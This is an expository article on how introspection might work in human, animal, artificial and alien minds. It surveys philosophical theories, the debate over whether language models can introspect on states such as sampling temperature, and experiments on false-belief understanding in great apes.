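# How introspection could differ across human, animal, artificial and alien minds

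## What introspection is, and the main theories of how humans do it

Introspection is the process by which a mind represents its own current mental states in a form it can use to control what it is doing. Descartes thought that people could not be wrong about their current thoughts. Few philosophers now agree, though most still think that people know their own minds better than outsiders do, or at least in a different way. Nearly all of their theories of introspection concern adult humans. A smaller and newer literature covers how introspection might work in animals, artificial systems and alien minds.

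A car cuts in front of a cyclist and she gets angry. Her pulse rises and she shouts. A moment later she notices that she is angry and decides to let the car go. At the next lights she tells a friend that the driver made her furious. Being angry, noticing the anger and reporting it are separate, and one can occur without another. People can snap at their colleagues all afternoon without realising that they are in a temper. Someone who knows she is angry may say that she is fine, and an actor can say he is furious and feel nothing. The distinction matters because experimenters mostly observe the report and have to infer the other two from it.

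The anger is a first-order state, meaning a mental state about the world, in this case the car. So are the cyclist's perception of the car and her belief that the driver saw her. Her awareness of being angry is about one of those states, the anger. It represents the anger roughly as a fuel gauge represents the level in a tank, in that it normally varies with the anger and can be wrong. How she becomes aware of it also matters. She could have learned of her anger by seeing her face in a shop window, but few philosophers would call that introspection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) points out.

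Metacognition, a capacity closely related to introspection, is the monitoring and regulating of one's own thinking. Proust (2025), in *Metacognition*, gives the example of judging whether a problem is within one's reach. Such a judgment can rest on a feeling, like having a name on the tip of the tongue, or on a belief about oneself, like being bad at maths. Researchers disagree about whether the feeling alone is enough for metacognition, or whether the thinker must also judge her own uncertainty.

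Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states. In the usual test, a child watches Jill put a toy in a drawer and leave the room. Someone then moves the toy to a cupboard, and the child has to say where Jill will look for it. Younger children say the cupboard, where the toy is. They typically switch to the right answer, the drawer, in the preschool years, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the same shift in children worldwide. People use theory of mind mostly to understand others, and one of the main disputes about introspection is whether they also use it to learn about their own minds.

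### Five accounts of the human case

Locke thought the mind has something like an extra sense pointed inward, and David Armstrong gave this idea its modern form in 1968 when he described introspection as a "self-scanning process in the brain". His best-known example is a long-distance truck driver who "comes to" after hours on the road and realises that he has been steering and braking without being aware of it. The driver must have been perceiving the road, or he would have crashed, but he was not aware of perceiving it. Armstrong treats that awareness as a separate grade of consciousness, as Closer to Truth's *Armstrong's Higher-Order Perception Theory* explains. On this view, a pain and the awareness of it are also separate states, and the first normally causes the second, so introspection can go wrong just as vision can. Sydney Shoemaker objected that introspection is a poor match for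 the senses, because red looks a certain way but noticing that one sees red does not add a second look. Defenders of inner sense have generally conceded this but still claim that the mind has a mechanism for detecting its own states.

Nichols and Stich (2004), in *Reading One's Own Mind*, also keep the detector, but theirs produces beliefs that contain concepts such as "desire". They picture the mind as having a Belief Box and a Desire Box. Saying that a representation is in the Desire Box means only that it behaves as desires do, not that it sits in a particular place in the brain. Suppose someone wants it to be sunny tomorrow. A Monitoring Mechanism copies "it will be sunny tomorrow" from the Desire Box, puts "I desire that" in front of it, and places the result in the Belief Box. Nichols and Stich think such a device would be trivial to build. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of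 Philosophy, Alvin Goldman objects that they leave out the hard part, which is how the mechanism tells whether it is copying a belief or a desire. He argues that a state is a desire because of its whole pattern of causes and effects, which a simple copier has no way to inspect. For perceptions, Nichols and Stich suggest a similar but more complex device, and they admit that they have no idea how to describe it further.

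On Alex Byrne's account, people learn about their own minds mostly by looking outward. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, to use Gareth Evans's example, you consider armies and treaties rather than the contents of your head. Philosophers call this transparency, because one sees through the belief to its subject matter. Byrne turns the observation into a rule. Just as a person can follow the rule "if the doorbell rings, believe that someone is at the door", she can follow the rule "if P, believe that you believe that P". This rule is very safe, though it looks reckless, because anyone who applies it has already concluded that P. She therefore believes that P, and her belief about herself is true even when P is false. Byrne offers similar treatments of intention, thinking, seeing and desire. Anger looks harder to treat this way, because although a cyclist might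 move from "that driver behaved outrageously" to "I am angry", a calm person can accept the first without being angry.

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that people work out their own beliefs and desires with the same theory of mind they use on everyone else. Her evidence comes from small children. A three-year-old who opens a candy box and finds pencils says that another child, who has not looked inside, will think the box contains pencils. She also tends to say that she thought so herself before she opened it. Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff found that children passed tests about their own minds and other people's at about the same ages: before three for pretending and imagining, between three and four for desire, and after four for false belief. In *How we know our minds* (1993), Gopnik concludes that the adult sense of knowing one's own mind directly is an illusion. She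 compares it to the experience of a chess expert, who seems to see that a move is strong because the reasoning has become too practised to notice. But the candy-box result concerns a belief the child held a minute ago and has since dropped. She might detect her present beliefs well enough and still be unable to make sense of an outdated one.

Nichols and Stich reply with the case of a person sitting still. She can say in detail what she is thinking about, though her behaviour gives no clue. She could not work this out by applying a theory of mind to her outward behaviour alone. If she also uses some inner evidence, defenders of the account have to say what it is, and Gopnik's suggestion of a "Cartesian buzz" explains little. If she has direct access to her beliefs and desires, she already knows the answer and does not need a theory to infer it.

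Carruthers (2011), in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of ...*, fills the gap with inner speech and mental imagery. On his view, we use a single mindreading faculty to understand both ourselves and others, and it receives only sensory input. The woman sitting still hears herself silently say "I must ring the bank" and interprets the words much as she would if someone else had said them. She does not notice that she is interpreting because the faculty operates on the assumption that its access to her own mind is direct, and so does not check for other interpretations.

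Carruthers's main evidence is that people misreport their attitudes in ways that direct access should prevent. In a typical experiment, students who oppose a rise in tuition fees write an essay in favour of one. Some are led to feel that they have little choice, while others sign a statement that they are writing it freely. Afterwards, only the free-choice group reports weaker opposition to the rise, and sometimes even mild support, although the two groups' essays argue equally well. Carruthers thinks these students see themselves as having freely done something bad, feel bad about it, and then give whichever answer makes them feel better. If the first question is how important the issue is, they call it unimportant and still oppose the rise as strongly as before. This order effect is hard to explain if the students had really changed their minds before they were questioned. They also don't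 seem to be lying, since knowingly lying should make them feel worse.

The essay results show that people sometimes infer their attitudes from their own behavior and get them wrong, but not that they always work that way. Nichols and Stich allow for two routes, a monitor that is usually right and a theory of mind that sometimes interferes, and the errors could come from the second. Carruthers replies that nobody has given a principled account of when each route operates, and that the errors occur with ordinary thoughts to which people should have been paying attention. His demand for such an account is fair, but his own view also has a gap. A commentator on his paper points out that to learn that saying "fees should not rise" in inner speech goes with believing it, a person would seem to need some other way of checking what she believes.

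David Chalmers and Brie Gertler defend an account of how we introspect conscious experiences in particular. When the cyclist attends to the hot, tight feeling of her anger and thinks "it feels like this", the feeling is itself part of her thought. Because nothing has to detect the feeling and report it, there is much less room for error than with a scanner. Philosophers call this direct relation to an experience acquaintance. One drawback, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, is that a thought containing an experience presumably ends when the experience does. Chalmers accepts that such thoughts are of limited use in speech or in generalising. Some philosophers also doubt that a feeling could be part of a belief, since they think beliefs are made up of concepts.

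Phenomenal consciousness is the felt quality of experience, such as what it is like to be angry or to see red. Illusionists hold that no mental state has this quality and that introspection misrepresents some states as having it. Kammerer and Frankish (2023) write as illusionists in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, so they take seriously the idea that people may be deeply mistaken about their own minds.

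### From human introspection to possible introspection

Kammerer and Frankish ask in what ways any system, natural or artificial, could represent its own current mental states and use the information. They do not try to settle which account is right about humans. They give four reasons for asking their question, in rising order of importance. The least important is that the question is interesting and nobody has pursued it systematically. A more important one is that asking it puts the existing theories into a common vocabulary, so that philosophers, psychologists and roboticists can see where their models differ.

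Their third reason starts from perception. We know that senses can be foreign to ours because snakes detect infrared and bats find their way by echo. We have no equally vivid example of foreign introspection, so we can easily assume that the human kind is the only kind. Working out the alternatives would help separate the features that any introspecting mind must have from those that humans merely happen to have. It would also raise the question of why evolution produced the human mechanisms when others could have done the job.

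Their most important reason is that people already share the planet with minds unlike the typical human one, including those of other animals and neurodivergent people, and will increasingly share it with artificial ones. They compare their project to work by Stuart Bartlett and Michael Wong, who coined the word "lyfe" for a category wider than life on Earth to give astrobiologists some idea of what to look for. Browning and Veit (2023), in *Studying Introspection in Animals and AIs*, agree that such work is needed, because research that looks only at humans can at best produce a theory of human introspection.

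Kammerer and Frankish approach introspection as an engineer would. They begin with what they call a minimal mind, which has sensors, can act, and lives among other minds like itself. It has perceptions, beliefs and desires, but no introspection. If it is also given anger, the anger will make it shout and shove, but nothing in it will represent the anger. Each theory of human introspection suggests a design for what an engineer could add.

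| Theory | What the engineer adds | What happens when the mind gets angry |
|---|---|---|
| Inner sense | A scanner wired to the anger | The scanner produces something like a sensation |
| Inner sense with concepts | A device that copies states and labels them | The belief "I am angry" appears |
| Transparency | A rule leading from judgments about the world to judgments about itself | "He wronged me" leads to "I am angry" |
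| Self-applied theory of mind | A theory of minds, which it applies to itself | It hears its own raised voice and infers anger |
| Acquaintance | No separate detector | The anger becomes part of the thought about it |

The last row fits awkwardly because acquaintance theorists usually describe a basic relation between a subject and their experience, with no representation in between. That leaves no obvious component to install, and Kammerer and Frankish treat acquaintance as a limiting case.

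These theories compete as accounts of humans. If humans learn of their beliefs only by interpreting inner speech, then they have no monitor that copies from the Belief Box. But if an engineer could build one mind that uses a monitor and another that interprets its own speech, then both methods are possible, and a single mind might use both. A theory that is wrong about humans could therefore still describe a possible mind, such as a robot that knew its own beliefs only by interpreting its own speech, as Carruthers proposes people do. A possible design might still be nearly useless to the mind that had it.

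Language models talk about themselves more readily than other artificial systems do. A language model is a neural network that its developers train to predict text, and then usually train further to answer as an assistant. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network computes new numbers from the previous layer's, and these internal numbers are called activations. At the end, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A sampling step converts the scores into probabilities and picks the next token, and the cycle repeats. Before converting the scores, the program divides each one by a setting called the temperature, T, so a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). If two tokens score 2 and 1, the first is about 2.7 times as likely as the second at a temperature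 of 1, about 7.4 times at 0.5, and only about 1.6 times at 2. Raising the temperature therefore makes the text less predictable. Because the division happens after the network has finished computing, the temperature used to sample a token does not affect the activations behind that token. Unless someone states the setting, the model's only evidence of it is the text produced so far. When a model outputs "I am not sure", the words come from this same cycle, and it takes further work to find out whether any awareness of a state lies behind the report.

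Anyone who wants to describe how a mind introspects, whether it belongs to a person, an octopus or a language model, has to answer much the same questions:

- Does anything it does count as introspection?
- Which of its states does it represent, and how does it sort them?
- How does the process work?
- How many such processes does it have, and where does the mind they belong to end?
- How often are they right?
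- What does it use the information for?

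## Deciding what counts as introspection

Kammerer and Frankish count a process as introspection if it gives a mind representations of its own current mental states that it can use to control what it is doing. Their definition is deliberately loose about what is represented, what counts as representing it, and how the mind uses the representations.

Introspection must be about the system's own current mental states. These include beliefs, desires, perceptions and moods, along with any states that have similar functions in robots or aliens. A state can be current even if the system has not been thinking about it. If a woman considers whether she believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia and finds that she does, she is representing a current belief, even though she had not thought about Canberra for months.

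The system must also represent the state, rather than just be driven by it. The representation can be anything from a full belief to a bare sensation, and it can be wrong.

Finally, the information must be available for controlling behaviour on the spot. A man at a party notices that he badly wants to start an argument with his brother-in-law, knows that he would regret it, and goes to help in the kitchen. He could also have used what he noticed to warn his wife or hide his mood, or stored it and declined the next invitation. Kammerer and Frankish require only that the information be available, so he need not use it, just as a meditator may never act on what she finds. They also assume that the information reaches the mind as a whole, either as a belief about oneself or as a feeling that can directly prompt such a belief, so a signal that stays inside a single subsystem does not count.

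Kammerer and Frankish read the target condition *de re*, so a system that introspects must represent something that is in fact a mental state, but need not represent it as mental. Suppose a tourist notices a woman outside a café and takes her for a waiter, but she is a spy. He is thinking about a spy in the *de re* sense, because she is one, but not in the *de dicto* sense, because he does not think of her as a spy. Similarly, an animal might feel a weight on its back whenever it is afraid, and learn to stay near cover until the weight lifts. If the feeling represents its fear, the animal introspects, even if it has no concept of fear or of minds.

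The *de dicto* reading would exclude every creature that lacks a concept of the mental before anyone had studied those creatures. The *de re* reading makes more work for researchers, who have to establish what the feeling represents. If the animal also feels the weight after running, when it is not afraid, the feeling probably represents a fast heartbeat, and the animal is sensing its body.

### Stoljar's objection

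Stoljar (2023), in *How Not to Identify a Research Programme Concerning Introspection*, argues that a definition this loose does not pick out anything one could study. He calls the project a "science of Tuesdays", a phrase he takes from the title of a book review by Jerry Fodor. Things that happen on Tuesdays have nothing else in common, so one could not learn about some of them by studying others.

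Stoljar makes the point with a parody. "Bistrospection" is any process by which a cognitive system represents local restaurants and can use the information to control its behaviour. If aliens land in front of an Indian restaurant and mistake it for a rival group's fuel store, they are bistrospecting, because what they represent is in fact a restaurant. Stoljar is also bistrospecting when he looks up places to eat on his phone. Apart from being cases of representation, the two have nothing interesting in common, and a theory of one would not help explain the other.

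The parody works only if forms of self-representation have as little in common as forms of restaurant-representation, which is open to question. Birds, bats and aeroplanes fly by different means, but it is reasonable to study flight as a single topic because anything that flies has to solve some of the same problems. Minds that regulate themselves may also face shared problems, such as which states to track and how quickly. Kammerer and Frankish make roughly this argument when they propose concentrating on forms of introspection that serve self-control efficiently. But they have not yet shown that the efficient forms have much in common, so Stoljar's worry remains unanswered.

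Stoljar also objects to Kammerer and Frankish's claim that a scientist who applies a theory to her own behaviour or brain images is not introspecting. They argue that with current technology the method would not usually supply information in time to control what she is doing. Stoljar finds this baffling. Jonas Salk tested his polio vaccine on himself in the 1950s, and presumably formed beliefs about his own body from the evidence and acted on them. Someone could do the same with her unconscious mental states, and nothing in the definition would exclude her. The word "usually" allows for cases where the information does arrive in time, and the current state of technology seems irrelevant to a project about possible minds.

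Stoljar is right about this, because the user of a fast enough scanner would meet every condition. Kammerer and Frankish could accept that she introspects, as they already do for people who apply a theory of mind to themselves. But they could not then also say that self-study with instruments is different in kind from introspection.

Stoljar proposes that introspection should concern only conscious mental states and should use a distinctive process, meaning one that differs from the perception and inference we use to learn about other people's conscious states. The scientist no longer counts as introspecting, however fast her scanner is, because she could also use it on a colleague. The definition gives an engineer who wants to build an introspecting machine a clear but difficult goal. It also separates introspection from theory of mind. Under the looser definition, a person who infers anger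 from a raised voice is introspecting if the voice is her own but not if it is her neighbour's, which Stoljar finds curious. Different minds could still have different distinctive processes. For instance, he does not think that humans are directly acquainted with their experiences, but he can imagine a mind that is.

Restricting introspection to distinctive processes excludes a robot that knows its beliefs only by interpreting its own speech, and it may exclude humans too. If Gopnik or Carruthers is right, people learn about their own beliefs with the same theory or faculty they use to learn about other people's, so they do not introspect those beliefs by Stoljar's definition. Stoljar accepts that this makes it a substantive question whether anyone introspects, and mentions that Gilbert Ryle would have said nobody does.

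Restricting introspection to conscious states excludes any system that tracks only its unconscious states, however well, and any machine that has no conscious states. Researchers would also have to find out whether an octopus is conscious before they could say whether it introspects, and consciousness is the harder question to settle.

Kammerer and Frankish's *The Landscape of Introspection* (2025) reprints their article with fifteen commentaries and a closing reply that revises and extends their proposal.

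### Two arguments for limits on possible introspection

Stoljar's complaint is that the definition covers too much to be useful. Someone might argue instead that many of the forms it covers are impossible, and that we can know this without examining any actual minds. Kammerer and Frankish consider two such arguments. One starts from phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience:

1. A system can introspect only if it has genuine mental states.
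2. It has genuine mental states only if it has phenomenally conscious ones.
3. Introspection presents phenomenally conscious states as they really are.
4. So any system that introspects has its phenomenally conscious states presented to it as they really are.

If this argument is sound, a mind can introspect only if it represents its experiences as felt and isn't badly wrong about them. John Searle held a view close to the premise that mentality requires consciousness, but many philosophers reject it. As illusionists, Kammerer and Frankish also reject it, and they find the premise about accuracy even less plausible.

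They also point out that most people think a creature could have conscious experiences without any mechanism for representing them. If such a creature is still aware of its experiences as they really are, that awareness must be built into the experiences themselves. Kammerer and Frankish describe a "qualiablind" creature that has this built-in awareness but cannot make judgments about its experiences or act on them, so the awareness does not help it control its behaviour. The premise about accuracy may be true of this kind of awareness, but it would not constrain mechanisms that produce usable representations.

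The other argument draws on Kant, who held that the thought "I think" must be able to accompany all of a person's representations:

1. A system can introspect only if it has genuine mental states.
2. It has genuine mental states only if it can judge of them, "These are my thoughts."
3. It can make that judgment only if it has the concepts of self and of thought.
4. So any system that introspects has both concepts.

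This would exclude the animal with the weight on its back, and every other mind whose introspection yields only sensations.

Kammerer and Frankish give both arguments the same reply. If genuine mentality does require phenomenal consciousness, "mental\*" can describe states that work like mental states but are not phenomenal, and "introspection\*" can mean the representation of states that are either mental or mental\*. Anyone persuaded by the argument can replace "introspection" with "introspection\*" throughout, and the project continues unchanged. Kammerer and Frankish add a second asterisk for the Kantian argument.

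The reply works well for their purpose. If someone insists that only mammals produce milk, a biologist who studies what pigeons feed their chicks can call it milk\* and continue the research. Similarly, a state that steers a robot away from danger does so whether or not we call it mental. But some people ask whether a machine introspects because they want to know whether its reports are evidence that it feels anything. For them, the argument from phenomenality is about more than terminology, and learning that the machine introspects\* would not answer their question.

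The reply also assumes that states could work like mental states without meeting the extra requirement. A Kantian might deny this, arguing that without the "I think" there is no single subject whose behaviour the states could guide. If true, this would limit which minds are possible. But it would need a strong defence, since a rat seems to manage its fears and hungers as one animal without judging that they are its own. The asterisks also don't answer Stoljar's objection, because introspection\* is an even wider category than the one he thought too wide to study.

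### The dispute over language models

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, adapt the loose definition to language models. They count a model's self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They write "internal" where Kammerer and Frankish have "mental", to avoid implying that the model is conscious.

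Comșa and Shanahan try the definition on two cases. In one, they asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and its account included reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no way of doing. A charitable reader could match "thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" to activations that represent elephants. But Comșa and Shanahan think it much more likely that the model was imitating how human writers talk about their work, so they don't count it as introspection.

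The other case concerns temperature, the setting that makes a model's choice of words more or less predictable. When Comșa and Shanahan asked an older version of Gemini to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At a high setting, it wrote a strange line about hordes stampeding for love and answered "HIGH". The setting affected the sentence's style, and the model reached its answer by reasoning about that style. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection, though they note that the model's answers were not always right. They compare it to theories on which people understand themselves by applying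 a theory of mind to their own behaviour.

They also point out that one model can take over another's conversation and carry on as if it had written the earlier turns. A report about "my" last answer would then concern a different system. They reduce this problem by having the model write the sentence and judge it within a single response, but they don't eliminate it, because a model works from whatever text it is given and a developer could insert another model's sentence halfway through the response.

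Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a report can be accurate and caused by the state it describes without being introspective. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature, wakes him and shows him the reading, and he correctly says that he has a fever. His temperature caused his report by way of the thermometer, but nobody would call this introspection. He learned of his fever without privileged access, which is a way of learning about one's own states that is better than an outsider's or different in kind. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can recognize in yourself without watching what you do.

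Song and colleagues therefore propose that an AI introspects when it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. The process need not be perfect. The definition has a practical purpose, because a model's reports about itself add nothing to an outside evaluation if evaluators could get the same information by using another model.

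Two studies tested four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families. In the first, each model wrote a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2, and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "HIGH" after a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. In the second, models judged the temperature behind sentences that they or other models had written. They did no better on their own sentences than on other models', and no better than chance on either.

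These results are strong evidence against the temperature case. Answers at chance level are not accurate, so the four models arguably fail even Comșa and Shanahan's definition, although the older Gemini models were no longer available for a direct comparison. The studies are much weaker evidence about introspection in general, because a model's activations do not directly reflect the temperature, so even a model with excellent access to them would have to guess. Song and colleagues leave open whether larger or better models might introspect, and *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models do have privileged access to their own policies, meaning their tendencies to respond in particular ways.

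Under this definition, whether a model introspects depends on how easily an outsider could get the same information. Awkwardly, this means a model would stop introspecting if researchers invented a quick way to read its activations, even though nothing in the model had changed. Likewise, if a husband could see that his wife was angry before she noticed it herself, she would not count as introspecting about her anger.

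More recently, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) requires a language model's report to be accurate and the model to represent the state it reports, rather than simply translate it into words. A model that outputs "love" because it has an impulse to say "love" need not have represented that impulse. The definition also requires grounding. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts this definition and explains grounding as meaning that a change in the state would change the report. Kammerer and Frankish also require a representation of the state, which Comșa and Shanahan leave out. The accuracy requirement is stricter than Kammerer and Frankish's account, which allows that a mind could introspect and be wrong.

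Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, thinks that all of the looser definitions leave out the subject who introspects. A fictional character's diary may be full of self-examination, but no character exists to do the examining. She argues that language models are in a similar position. Each step of a conversation is processed separately, possibly in a different data centre, and only the written record connects the steps. She argues that this connection is not the kind of psychological continuity that makes someone the same subject from one moment to the next. She grants that a model may still have rich internal representations. Since some people will think a subject could exist and introspect during a single pass through the network, she also offers an argument that does not depend on persistence.

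Sydney Shoemaker observed that a person who feels hungry may be mistaken about the feeling, but she cannot sensibly wonder, "Someone is hungry, but is it me?" Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. A model that judges its sampling temperature from a sentence lacks this immunity, because the sentence is public and another system could have written it. Zakharova suggests testing whether models judge their own text better than other models' text, the comparison Song and colleagues made.

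This is a good argument against the temperature case, but it does not apply to a report that depends on a model's own activations. It is also unclear whether every introspecting mind must have the immunity. Two robots that shared a data link might each receive signals of the other's alarm and have to work out whose alarm it was. That alone would be an odd reason to say that neither could introspect.

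Zakharova's last argument is that self-monitoring is too common to be introspection. A smart heating system measures the temperature in each room, adjusts the radiators and sends updates to the owner's phone. The human body regulates sweating and fights infections without anyone introspecting. Kammerer and Frankish can exclude the immune system, because its signals do not reach the mind as a whole, and the heating system, because it has no mental states. Zakharova replies that the heating system's mechanism could be exactly like an introspective one, so the difference in what it monitors is too small to matter. But what a mechanism monitors often does matter. A thermometer works the same way in an oven and in a child's mouth, but only in the mouth can it detect a fever. Her argument is more convincing when she imagines thermostats whose readings happen to track the owner's mental states.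 The owner could then learn about those states by checking his phone, and Kammerer and Frankish would have to count this as introspection, just as they would have to count what the scientist does with a fast scanner.

### Five cases under three definitions

Song and colleagues wrote their definition for AI, but the comparison with an outside observer can be extended to animals and people.

| Case | Kammerer and Frankish | Stoljar | Song and colleagues |
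|---|---|---|---|
| A computer reads its own memory use | No, unless memory use is a mental state | No, it has no conscious state to represent | Yes as worded, but they could exclude low-level states |
| A scientist studies her own brain scan | Only if the results arrive in time to act on | No, the method would work on anyone | No, a colleague could read the same scan |
| A monkey declines a hard trial | Yes, if it represents its own uncertainty | Only if the uncertainty is conscious and the process distinctive | Only if it predicts its errors better than an onlooker could |
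| A language model infers its temperature from its text | No, the temperature is not a mental state | No, the same inference works on any text | No, other models do as well |
| A person notices a temptation | Yes | Yes, unless she infers it as she would for someone else | Yes, if she can tell better than a companion could |

Only Song and colleagues' definition, which they meant to be demanding, counts the computer as introspecting. The computer qualifies because its operating system can look up memory use with very little computation, while an outsider would have to attach instruments. Song and colleagues noticed this problem. They say that a model with a shortcut to the value of one neuron would not intuitively be introspecting, and that they could amend the definition to exclude such cases. Kammerer and Frankish mention memory use only as a comparison, to help readers imagine a mind that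 could sense how much energy its thoughts were using.

The temperature case does not count as introspection under Kammerer and Frankish's definition because temperature, a number that a program applies to the network's output, is not much like a belief or a mood. The model does represent the setting and could use the information, for instance by warning the user that its answers may be erratic. Comșa and Shanahan count the case as introspection only because they replaced "mental" with "internal" in the definition.

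Whether the monkey is introspecting depends on why it skips the trial, which we can't tell from its choice alone. It may skip because it registers its own uncertainty, or because it has learned that pictures of a certain kind rarely bring a reward. An onlooker who had seen the same pictures and rewards could also have learned that pattern.

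## Listing which mental states are represented and how they are sorted

Suppose an engineer builds two robots with the same beliefs, desires and moods, and gives each a scanner that detects these states in the same way. On a bad day both robots are irritable for hours, and when a driver cuts in front of them both get angry. The first robot's scanner produces the same signal for irritability and anger, while the second's produces a different signal for each, so only the second robot can tell a mood from an emotion. It can learn to wait a few minutes for its anger to pass, but to spend a quiet evening when it is irritable.

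Kammerer and Frankish use the word "repertoire" for the set of distinctions and descriptions that an introspective device can apply to mental states. In their terms, a device groups states when it treats them as the same or different types, and characterises them when it also represents what type they are. The robot with two signals groups its moods separately from its emotions, but its signals could be as uninformative as a green light and an amber one. The signals might not even indicate that they concern the robot's mind. To characterise the states, the robot would need concepts such as "mood" and "emotion".

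Two devices can also group states identically but characterise them differently. A robot might pick out its moods perfectly but mistake them for perceptions, so that when it was gloomy it seemed to see a gloomy world. Kammerer and Frankish think some mistakes of this kind could be useful. If a robot's mood sank whenever its battery ran low, and it mistook the mood for a perception of dangerous streets, it would stay at home and recharge.

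### Five features of a repertoire

There may be infinitely many possible repertoires, and humans may have no concepts for most of them. Kammerer and Frankish start with five features that people commonly attribute to human introspection. They turn each one into a question to ask about any mind, whether or not human introspection works that way.

The first is direction of fit, an idea they take from Elizabeth Anscombe. She imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper's list does not match his basket, he should change the contents of the basket. If the detective's list does not match, the detective should correct the list. Beliefs are like the detective's list and desires are like the shopper's. A being whose introspection ignored direction of fit would still take an umbrella when it believed that rain was coming, because its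 beliefs and desires would work as before. But if it introspected on a belief and a desire about rain, it could not tell which was which.

A repertoire may also separate perceptual states from cognitive ones. For example, one person sees that the kettle is boiling, while another believes it because a housemate shouted from the kitchen. A mind that can tell these states apart knows to doubt the perceptual one when steam obscures its view.

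Intentionality is the property of being about something. The belief that the train leaves at nine is about the train, and it is false if the train leaves at ten. Franz Brentano thought that all mental states are about something, but other philosophers doubt that aches are. A mind that characterises its beliefs as intentional can represent them as possibly wrong.

Relationality is easy to confuse with intentionality. A state is relational if it consists at least partly in a relation to something, as noticing does. A person can fear a spider that does not exist but cannot notice one. A mind could therefore represent its states as links to real things without representing them as correct or incorrect.

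The last feature is phenomenality, the felt quality that illusionists such as Kammerer and Frankish think no state really has. If they are right, no device could sort states by it, but a device could still characterise some states as phenomenal in response to another property they share. People plausibly describe their pains as phenomenal even if no states are, so humans could characterise states as having a feature without grouping them by it.

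Each feature raises more detailed questions, such as whether a mind that picks out perceptions separates seeing from hearing, and whether one that characterises states as felt sorts them into pleasant and unpleasant.

### Two features a machine could introspect

All five features come from humans, but a device could sort states by features that humans seem unable to introspect. Kammerer and Frankish suggest energy use. Mental arithmetic probably uses more energy than daydreaming, and a robot that could represent the difference might postpone energy-intensive thinking until it was near a charger. The effort people feel when doing a hard sum may be only a rough guide to energy use, since filling in a tedious form can feel more tiring than playing an absorbing game of chess, regardless of how much energy each uses.

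Their other suggestion is the history of a belief. A computer records when each of its files last changed, and a mind could keep similar records for its beliefs and sort them into those formed before noon and those formed later. Humans seem to have nothing like this. A man may be convinced that a colleague is unreliable and have no idea when he came to think so. Sometimes he can remember the conversation that persuaded him, but then he is recalling an event, and he may recall the wrong one. Such records would help if he learned on Friday that an informant had been lying to him since Monday. Without them, he would have to search his memory for everything she had told him, and would probably miss some of it. A mind with a full record could find every belief that came from her and check it.

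### What chimpanzees may represent

Chimpanzees may represent a different set of mental states than humans do. The evidence comes mostly from research on theory of mind, which began with chimpanzees in the late 1970s. Experiments since then indicate that they keep track of what others can see and know. For example, a low-ranking chimpanzee competing for food tends to go for the piece that a dominant rival has not seen. But for a long time, apes failed tests of false belief. When choosing between containers of food, their choices did not reflect what a mistaken competitor or helper would think. Kammerer and Frankish conclude from the older evidence that chimpanzees can represent another animal's knowledge of an actual situation or desire for an object that is present, but not a false belief or a desire for something absent.

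*Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, 2016) reports an easier test, in which apes only had to watch a film. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans saw a man chase an apelike character called King Kong, who hid in one of two haystacks. King Kong then ran away while the man was out of sight. The man came back and walked towards a point between the haystacks, giving no hint of where he would search. An eye tracker recorded which haystack each ape looked at first. An ape that expected the man to act on his false belief should look first at the haystack where he thought King Kong was hiding. Apes could not succeed by looking at King Kong's real location, because he was no longer in either haystack. The films also varied what the man saw, so that always picking the first or the last hiding place would not work.

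Thirty of the 40 apes looked at one of the haystacks as the man approached, and 20 of them looked first at the one that matched his false belief. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten. In a second film, King Kong stole a stone and hid it in one of two boxes, and 17 of 22 apes looked first at the box where the man wrongly believed it to be. This would happen by chance less than one time in fifty. The result was even stronger for the 29 apes that took part in both experiments.

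Krupenye and colleagues admit that apes could pass by following a rule that people search for things where they last saw them. In a follow-up, *Great apes use self experience to anticipate ...*, Kano and colleagues (2019) gave apes experience with a barrier that looked the same from a distance whether it was opaque or see-through. The apes then watched a film in which an object moved while a man was behind such a barrier. Only the apes that had found the barrier opaque expected him to search in the old place. Both groups saw the same film, so they could not have relied on the man's visible behaviour alone.

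This is good evidence that apes take account of what others can see, but weaker evidence that they represent beliefs. An ape could still get the right answer by following the rule about where someone last saw a thing. To do so, it would have to represent a past relation between the man and a real object, but not a belief that could be true or false.

Gaze is also difficult to interpret. Some laboratories have failed to reproduce the toddler result on which the 2016 test was modelled, and *Probing Nonhuman Primate Errors on False Belief Tasks* (Royka, Horschler and colleagues) describes the performance of both infants and nonhuman primates as inconsistent. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), a large collaborative study, tested the simpler distinction between a person who knows where something is and one who does not. The gaze of 703 adults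 reflected the difference, but the gaze of 521 toddlers did not show the predicted pattern. The researchers could not tell whether the toddlers lacked the ability or the test failed to reveal it.

None of this directly shows how chimpanzees represent themselves, since an animal might apply its theory of mind only to others. The barrier experiment comes closest, because the apes drew on their own experience. But an ape that looked through the barrier could have learned that the barrier is see-through without representing its own act of seeing.

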